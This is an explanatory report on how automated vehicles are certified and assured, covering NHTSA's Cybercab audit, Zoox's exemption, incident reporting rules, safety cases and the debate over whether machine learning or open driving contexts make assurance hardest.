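Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat car with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ26002, the same day. Tesla had told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable standards, and had not applied for an exemption. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles, while Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* reports a fleet of a few dozen. An audit query examines how a manufacturer concluded that its vehicles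 meet the standards, and is not a finding that it broke the law.

NHTSA wants to know how far Tesla's certification relied on deciding that some standards are not "applicable" to the Cybercab. That argument has some force for certain standards. One requires turn signals to cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and a manufacturer could argue that this is meaningless for a car without one. The argument is much weaker for the brake standard, which directly requires a foot control. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said in International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* that he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab could comply. Koopman expected Tesla to try a "creative interpretation" that regulators might need years to resolve while the cars kept driving.

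Two weeks later, NHTSA issued a special order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath by 30 September, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). Some of the requests concern the temporary steering wheel and pedals that Tesla has fitted to some Cybercabs for testing. NHTSA asked whether the company had relied on such equipment for its certification. If it had, removing the equipment before delivery might itself be illegal.

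Tesla has answered NHTSA, but the public version of its response contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). NHTSA may have received a full explanation, but nobody outside the agency and the company can judge it.

### The Zoox exemption

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, builds a similar vehicle with two facing rows of seats and no controls for a driver. Zoox also initially self-certified its vehicle, and NHTSA investigated. NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2025, and Zoox applied that month for an exemption from eight standards. NHTSA granted the exemption on 29 July 2026.

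NHTSA concluded that the vehicle is as safe as one that meets the standards it waived. According to The Straits Times, the exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years, and has these conditions:

- Zoox must report crashes and other problems, such as stopping inappropriately on the road.
- It must publish maps of where the vehicles operate.
- Its remote operators must work in the United States.
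- It may not sell the vehicles to the public.

NHTSA can change the conditions as it learns how the vehicles behave, or withdraw the exemption. Levin reports in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that Zoox still needs state permits in California before it can charge for rides there. It planned to start charging in Las Vegas in August.

The cap limits how many people a hidden fault can affect, but it also limits what NHTSA can learn. If 2,500 vehicles each drove 40,000 miles a year (an invented figure), they would cover 100 million miles a year. That would be enough for a solid comparison of injury crashes, but only a third of the mileage Zoox would need to show a death rate below one per 100 million miles.

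### Pedals and driving software

The audit will determine whether Tesla may sell a car without pedals, but it will reveal little about whether the Cybercab can drive safely. If Tesla lost and had to add a brake pedal, the software would drive as it did before. A result in Tesla's favor would not show whether the car stops for a child who runs into the road.

Conversely, a car can meet every equipment standard and still have dangerous software. Uber's Volvo in Tempe had a steering wheel and a brake pedal. Tesla's earlier robotaxis, modified Model Ys, keep the required controls, so their certification raises none of the questions in the Cybercab audit, but their software may be about as risky as the Cybercab's.

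Morrison drew this distinction when he announced the Zoox exemption, saying that the vehicle's systems exceeded what the waived standards require but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". The agency's main legal power over that system is to act on defects, usually after something has gone wrong. Shortly before the exemption, for instance, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because the software might not detect heavy smoke.

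The audit is still worthwhile. A police officer or firefighter may need to move a stranded car, and human controls make that easier. Self-certification also depends on manufacturers interpreting the standards honestly. If a company interprets the brake pedal rule too loosely, regulators have reason to look more closely at claims that are harder to check.

### Who has to report what

Since 2021 a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within the 30 seconds before impact. In 2025 the agency extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. These reports made independent studies of Waymo's record possible. But the order covers only crashes, so companies do not have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo's school bus violations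 after seeing a video.

The UN rules are broader because they require manufacturers to report safety events as well as collisions. For example, the draft guidance deals with a car that fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. The drafters have postponed dealing with one difficult case, in which a car stops where its designers intended but the location contributes to a collision.

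Either system works only if companies report honestly, which Cruise did not do in San Francisco. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or to give them false safety information. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes rather than to assign blame, much as the NTSB does.

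### Related laws and standards

Several other instruments apply to automated vehicles or to learned safety functions in general:

| Instrument | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of fully automated vehicles | In force since September 2022 |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in Britain | Law since May 2024, not yet fully in operation |
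| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard for safety cases | First published in 2020 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including some learned safety functions | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |

The EU regulation already contained much of the UN's approach. Its recitals, published on EUR-Lex, explain that automated driving is too complex for performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that their system is free of unreasonable risk. Once the UN regulation takes effect, the EU will probably soon add it to its approval rules.

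The British Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is almost the same standard as the UN's. Each authorised vehicle has a named company responsible for how it drives. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that rely on machine learning. An example might be a learned system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The meaning of "self-evolving" is open to dispute, because engineers usually freeze a network before use, after which it no longer evolves.

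An amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act affects cars only indirectly, because it leaves their detailed requirements to vehicle approval law. The EU must take the Act's principles into account when it revises that law.

### Checking before or after deployment

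The case for prior approval is that regulators can find some failures before anyone is hurt. If Arizona had asked for a safety case before it let Uber test on public roads, it would have found that the argument relied on one operator staying alert for hours, and could have demanded a second operator or proof that someone was checking the videos. Prior approval also gives a company's safety staff a deadline that managers cannot ignore.

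Supporters of self-certification can point to Waymo. Its 271 million driverless miles are the best evidence anyone has about such cars, and it drove them in a country with no federal standard for driving software. If regulators had set detailed requirements ten years earlier, they would have had to guess which failures mattered, and few would have guessed that a car might drive on past a school bus to get out of its way. Self-certification also leaves responsibility with the manufacturer, which cannot defend itself by saying that the government approved the design.

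The argument about learning is the stronger of the two, but experience improves safety only if the company reports it and corrects its cars. In the meantime, pedestrians bear a risk they did not agree to. A company can still be responsible under prior approval, as in Britain, where a company answers for the driving of an authorised car.

Prior approval has its own weakness in the UN system. One authority's decision counts in many countries, so a manufacturer may look for the least demanding authority. At a UN meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on an authority's competence also apply to authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. The receiving countries therefore depend on how well that authority assessed the vehicle.

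The two systems may become more alike. NHTSA is drafting voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety management systems, safety cases and remote assistance, and is accepting comments until July 2027. A country could also adopt the UN template and still let manufacturers certify their own compliance. Manufacturers would then have to write a safety case, but officials might not read it until after a crash.

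### Safety cases written to persuade

The manufacturer that writes the safety case also wants the approval. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson warned that this invites confirmation bias, because engineers who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. A long, well-organised document can also impress a reviewer more than its evidence justifies.

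The standard example is the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the type not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger of fuel near a very hot pipe. But the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork. They left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

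This is strong evidence that a safety case can fail badly, but not that other methods would have done better. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 and boiler inspectors paid by the boilers' owners also gave false confidence, and neither involved a safety case. The Nimrod document at least listed its open hazards, so a careful reviewer could have seen that the work was unfinished.

Critics have proposed several remedies. Leveson wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, because people find more problems when they are looking for them. A regulator could require this by having a separate team write the case against approval. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written with the people who operate the system, and wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start from the conclusion that the system is safe. Assurance claim points serve a similar purpose by requiring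 the author to state the doubts about each step. Publishing safety cases would also help. Readers can find the mistakes in SMIRK's safety case only because its developers released everything, whereas Tesla's answers to NHTSA show how little a company may choose to reveal. Manufacturers object that full publication would give away trade secrets, but they could publish the claims and test results without the code.

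UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, lists many hazards and common mistakes that a safety case has to address. It requires an independent assessment but sets no minimum score for driving performance. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If a manufacturer claims that its cars stop for school buses, it has to count how often they don't, and a count above the stated limit shows that the claim is false. A violation in Austin would then be evidence against the safety case even if no child was hurt.

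## Is the difficulty the learned component or the open context?

The UN rules set the same requirements for an automated driving system whether engineers programmed it or trained it. Researchers disagree about why such systems are hard to assure. Some attribute much of the difficulty to the open context, some put more weight on machine learning, and others hold that both contribute to the same problem. The answer affects where developers should spend their effort, because replacing a neural network with hand-written code will help little if the open context is the main problem, and a smaller operating area will not be enough if the network is.

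### Analysing behaviour before choosing a technology

Nolte and colleagues argue that the open context is a major source of the difficulty, because a system without learned components would drive on the same unpredictable streets. They accept that learned components add problems of their own, including opacity and doubts about the training data. But developers have to describe what the system may encounter whether or not it uses machine learning.

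They therefore recommend analysing what the vehicle should do before deciding how to build it. Their example is a car that approaches a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them:

1. The operational design domain consists of straight inner-city streets with one lane in each direction and parking lanes alongside.
2. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane at a speed that leaves no time to stop.
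3. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.
4. The analysis reveals a gap in the specification, which does not mention that hidden areas can contain people.
5. Engineers add hidden areas to the car's model of the world and require it to respond to people who may be in them.
6. If they choose learned perception, they also require training data with labelled hidden areas.

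Only the last step depends on the technology. Suppose the pedestrian would become visible 8 metres ahead (an invented distance). With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², the highest speed v at which the car can still stop is given by

v/2 + v²/16 = 8, so v = 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h.

This limit applies to any car, however its engineers built it. But the half second includes the time the car needs to recognise her. If a network misses her in the first few images and the reaction takes a full second, the car covers all 8 metres before it starts to brake. Whether the car meets the requirement set by the street therefore depends on the network. Nolte and colleagues call their example rough and say that no complete method yet exists for connecting required behaviour to training data.

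### Confidence before testing

Philip Koopman attributes more of the difficulty to machine learning. Nolte and colleagues cite his slides for a 2024 US Department of Transportation workshop, in which he wrote that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", meaning the V-model. Engineers who have specified, reviewed and traced every part have grounds for confidence before testing begins, and the tests then confirm or refute it. Training a component on data removes much of that rigour, so more of the confidence has to come from testing.

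Bayesian statistics can express this argument. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the test results, and Bayes' rule combines it with those results. In a simple model, the engineers' belief in a rate of r fatal failures per mile is proportional to e^(−mr). The larger m is, the more confident they are that the rate is low. The probability of n miles without a failure is e^(−nr), as in the calculation for Waymo. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

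e^(−mr) × e^(−nr) = e^(−(m + n)r).

The evidence from the design counts as m failure-free miles, added to the n failure-free miles driven in testing. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one per 100 million miles, m + n must reach about 300 million. If good engineering justifies an m of 270 million, 30 million test miles are enough, but if it justifies only 10 million, the car needs 290 million test miles.

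The weakness is that nobody can measure m. In its fault tree for the Therac-25, AECL also expressed strong confidence before the machine was used, but had no basis for that confidence. A prior helps only if outsiders can examine the reasons for it.

Koopman helped organise a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where participants discussed why learned components give so few such reasons. According to *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), hardware follows physical laws and ordinary software follows logical ones. Engineers use these laws to decide what to control and test, but no comparable theory exists for learned models. The participants had also seen companies drive a certain distance with a safety driver and then extrapolate the result to driving without one. They proposed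 using a strong safety case as the prior instead, and updating its individual claims with data from the road. This would require handling correlations between the measurements, which remains an open problem.

Nolte and colleagues reply that the open context also weakens the prior. The failure rate can be divided into two parts:

r = r_build + r_spec.

Some failures occur because the system departs from its specification, and others because the specification omits a situation or gets it wrong. Tracing every line of code to a requirement can reduce the first kind of failure but reveals little about the second. Engineers who did this for a city driving system would still need many miles of driving to discover what they had left out.

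Koopman does not deny this, but argues in the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that open environments contain a huge number of rare situations, each too unlikely to appear in the training data but together too frequent to ignore. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of dangerous situation and a car meets each kind once in 10 billion miles (the numbers are invented). The car then meets a dangerous situation every 100,000 miles on average, and a developer who corrects 1,000 kinds has removed only 1 per cent of the problem. The two sides therefore differ mainly in emphasis.

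The essay also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and concludes that every mistake without an equipment defect involves one. That conclusion is too broad, because no amount of training would have changed Uber's rule against braking hard when braking could reduce an impact but not prevent it.

### Systematic task complexity

Burton and McDermid hold that automation in an open context and machine learning both amplify the same complexity, which increases uncertainty about specification, performance and assurance. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) came close to this view earlier in *Assured Autonomy*, a report from a US workshop. They write that open environments make every element of assurance more difficult, and that learned functions bring further risks, such as learning unsafe behaviour.

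Burton and McDermid propose that regulators consider a task's systematic complexity before they allow a system into service. They define it as the difficulty of completely modelling everything that matters for a function and the situations in which it operates. Their example is the contrast between reading speed-limit signs and recognising pedestrians in a city. They do not work through it in detail, but applying their five criteria gives roughly this result:

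| Criterion | Speed-limit signs | Pedestrians in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying safe behaviour and tolerable risk | Display the number on the sign that applies | Depends on what each person may do next |
| Technical uncertainty | Standard shapes and colours | Varied clothing, posture and visibility |
| Understanding behaviour after an incident | Compare the display with the sign | Separate errors in detection, prediction and braking |
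| Suitable methods of assessment | Tests based on an official catalogue | No complete catalogue of people |
| Monitoring in service | Compare the display with mapped limits | A missed person may leave no record |

Unlike the labels "learned" and "open", the measure distinguishes between the two tasks, but it has no unit or agreed scoring criteria. Burton and McDermid expect it to remain relative, with regulators comparing a new task to a well-understood one, such as lane keeping in good weather on mapped roads. A regulator could use it to rank two tasks but would still have to decide how much complexity is too much.

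### The earlier cases on the grid

The disagreement is easier to judge with the earlier cases sorted by context and function:

| Case | Context | Function | Relevance to the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Mostly closed | Designed, no software | Assurance failed without either change. |
| Therac-25 | Closed | Programmed | The fatal error was in ordinary code. |
| ACAS Xu | Nearly closed | Learned | Engineers could prove some properties because they could describe every input. |
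| Epic's sepsis model | Open | Learned | The first version performed poorly even though its type of model has readable weights. |
| IDx-DR | Narrowed | Learned | A trial could test the software under conditions close to its approved use. |
| Uber in Tempe | Open | Mixed | Unstable classification combined with unsafe rules for tracking and braking. |
| Cruise in San Francisco | Open | Mixed | Perception lost the woman, and apparently programmed rules moved the car. |
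| SMIRK | Nearly closed, simulated | Learned | The system missed a road worker too often although its domain included him. |
| SimLingo | Simulated, with spoken-language instructions | Learned | Its safety argument contains no error rates that could separate the causes. |
| Waymo's school buses | Open | Mixed | The recall report does not state whether the faulty prediction method was learned. |

The Cybercab audit has no place in the table because it concerns pedals and other equipment.

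ACAS Xu comes closest to isolating the learned component, because engineers compared the networks with the original table in the same simulated encounters. The average collision risk hardly changed, but assuring the networks took far more work. SMIRK shows that a learned component can also perform worse, even in a nearly closed context where nothing about the road worker was unforeseen.

Both medical systems are learned, and the retinopathy system, which has the narrower context, was easier to assure. This supports Nolte and colleagues only weakly, because sepsis is also harder to define than retinopathy.

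In the robotaxi cases, investigators cannot tell whether the learned component or the open context caused a whole vehicle's difficulties. They can still attribute some individual faults, such as the gap in Uber's specification for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, to one or the other.

None of the cases involves a completely hand-written system driving in a city, which would be the most useful comparison for settling the dispute. For pedestrian recognition, such a system may never exist, because engineers turned to machine learning when they could not write the specification. The open context is therefore part of the reason for using a learned component, and nobody can say how much of the difficulty comes from each. Burton and McDermid's account fits perception best. For decisions such as when to brake or pull over, engineers following the order of work that Nolte and colleagues recommend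 would probably have found several of the faults.

### Restricting the task

One practical response is to narrow the function or its context. Burton and McDermid suggest that regulators could require this until existing standards are sufficient to assess the system. IDx-DR was similarly limited to one camera and one group of patients.

The main objection is that a vehicle has to detect when it is leaving its operational domain, using the same imperfect sensors it drives with. The National Academies describe training a separate detector on examples from just outside the domain. This detector would have to catch almost every departure without raising too many false alarms. To use invented figures, a detector that checked once a second and gave a false alarm in one check out of 1,000 would stop the car about every 17 minutes. A less sensitive detector would stop the car less often but miss more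 departures. The context inside the domain would still be open even if the detector were perfect.

### Restricting the learned part

Developers can instead keep the learned part small and surround it with conventional safeguards. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, engineers have successfully applied formal verification to decision-making and path planning. A car could use a neural network to find pedestrians and verified code to decide how to respond. Developers can also add a plausibility check, which tests whether successive observations fit how objects can move or change. Such a check might have flagged the system's changing classification of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

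These safeguards can remove the benefit for which engineers chose machine learning. Participants at Dagstuhl warned that conventional safeguards greatly reduce the advantage of a network's ability to generalise, and that engineers may be unable to write rule-based monitors for some learned components. Engineers also have to decide whether the car follows the monitor or the network when the two disagree. If it always follows the monitor, a crude rule can stop the car for a plastic bag, but letting the network override the monitor reduces the protection it offers.

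### Estimating risk during operation

A third approach moves part of the assurance from design time to runtime. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes machines that continually assess what they can currently do safely and how dangerous the situation and their intended action are. They then adjust their behaviour, for example by slowing down.

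Their most concrete example is a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of a tractor from another manufacturer. The baler's maker cannot know in advance how reliable the tractor's functions are, so safety experts approve a set of conditional guarantees for each machine before use. When a farmer connects the two, the tractor reports what it can guarantee, and the baler calculates what the two can safely do together and may set a lower maximum speed. These checks use simple yes-or-no logic, so engineers can assure them with conventional methods.

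The same approach could help the car that passes parked vehicles. On a dry road, its limit was 29 km/h. If deceleration on a wet road reached only 4 m/s² (an assumed value), the limit would fall to about 22 km/h. A fixed rule would have to apply the lower limit in all weather, but a car that measured the road surface could keep the higher limit on dry roads. If its camera network became less certain and needed one second to react, the limit on a dry road would be about 21 km/h.

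Burton and McDermid raise the main objection to such self-adapting systems. If engineers can state the conditions in which the system should adapt, they can build the main system to handle them. The supervising part may also miss conditions that nobody anticipated, and it helps with these only if it uses a fundamentally different model of the situation from the main system.

Learned estimates of uncertainty do not easily provide that difference. The National Academies explain that networks tend to represent only the features they needed for training. If every pedestrian in the data stood upright, for instance, a network might not represent posture and so might not register a person lying in the road as unusual. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty estimates are often so high that they would trigger a response too often. They also accept that AI-based risk models may not be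 dependable enough for safety, so a conventional last layer of defence has to ensure it. Their approach can make a safe system less cautious, but it does not yet replace the evidence that the system is safe.

### The research agendas

The National Academies call for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering. The research they recommend includes tools for specifying data, ways to prevent networks from learning misleading correlations, and better measures of uncertainty for complex predictions. They also want better verification methods, because researchers still test current ones on small image collections, and they are orders of magnitude behind the networks now used for perception.

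One proposal addresses the problem with averages that SMIRK's road worker revealed. Public test data would divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. Developers would then have to keep the risk acceptable for many different mixtures of scenarios. If pᵢ is the share of scenario i, eᵢ its error rate and hᵢ the harm from an error, the total risk is

R = p₁e₁h₁ + p₂e₂h₂ + … .

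If the shares can take any values, R stays below a limit only when eᵢhᵢ is below it in every scenario. Good results for most pedestrians could no longer compensate for poor results with road workers. However, the National Academies recognise that a system trained to meet this requirement may become extremely conservative.

The Dagstuhl agenda focuses more on how components relate to the whole system. Troubitsyna and colleagues want methods for deriving a network's performance requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, and for updating safety cases as evidence arrives from the road. They also ask whether several unreliable learned components can form a more reliable system. The participants named the operating environment as the primary source of uncertainty, but they also considered the lack of a theory of learned models a serious obstacle.

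The National Academies expect developers to detect new situations, collect data on them and retrain the system. Koopman's 2026 essay, though not a direct reply, warns that retraining may not work. It cites a March 2026 Wired article about a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct, but presents this as speculation.

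Koopman expects robotaxis to depend on remote assistants for a long time, and thinks they are at least a decade away from handling enough rare situations on their own, if they ever can. The assistants can help only if the car detects when it needs help. He considers this detection a major unsolved problem, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations their training did not prepare them for.
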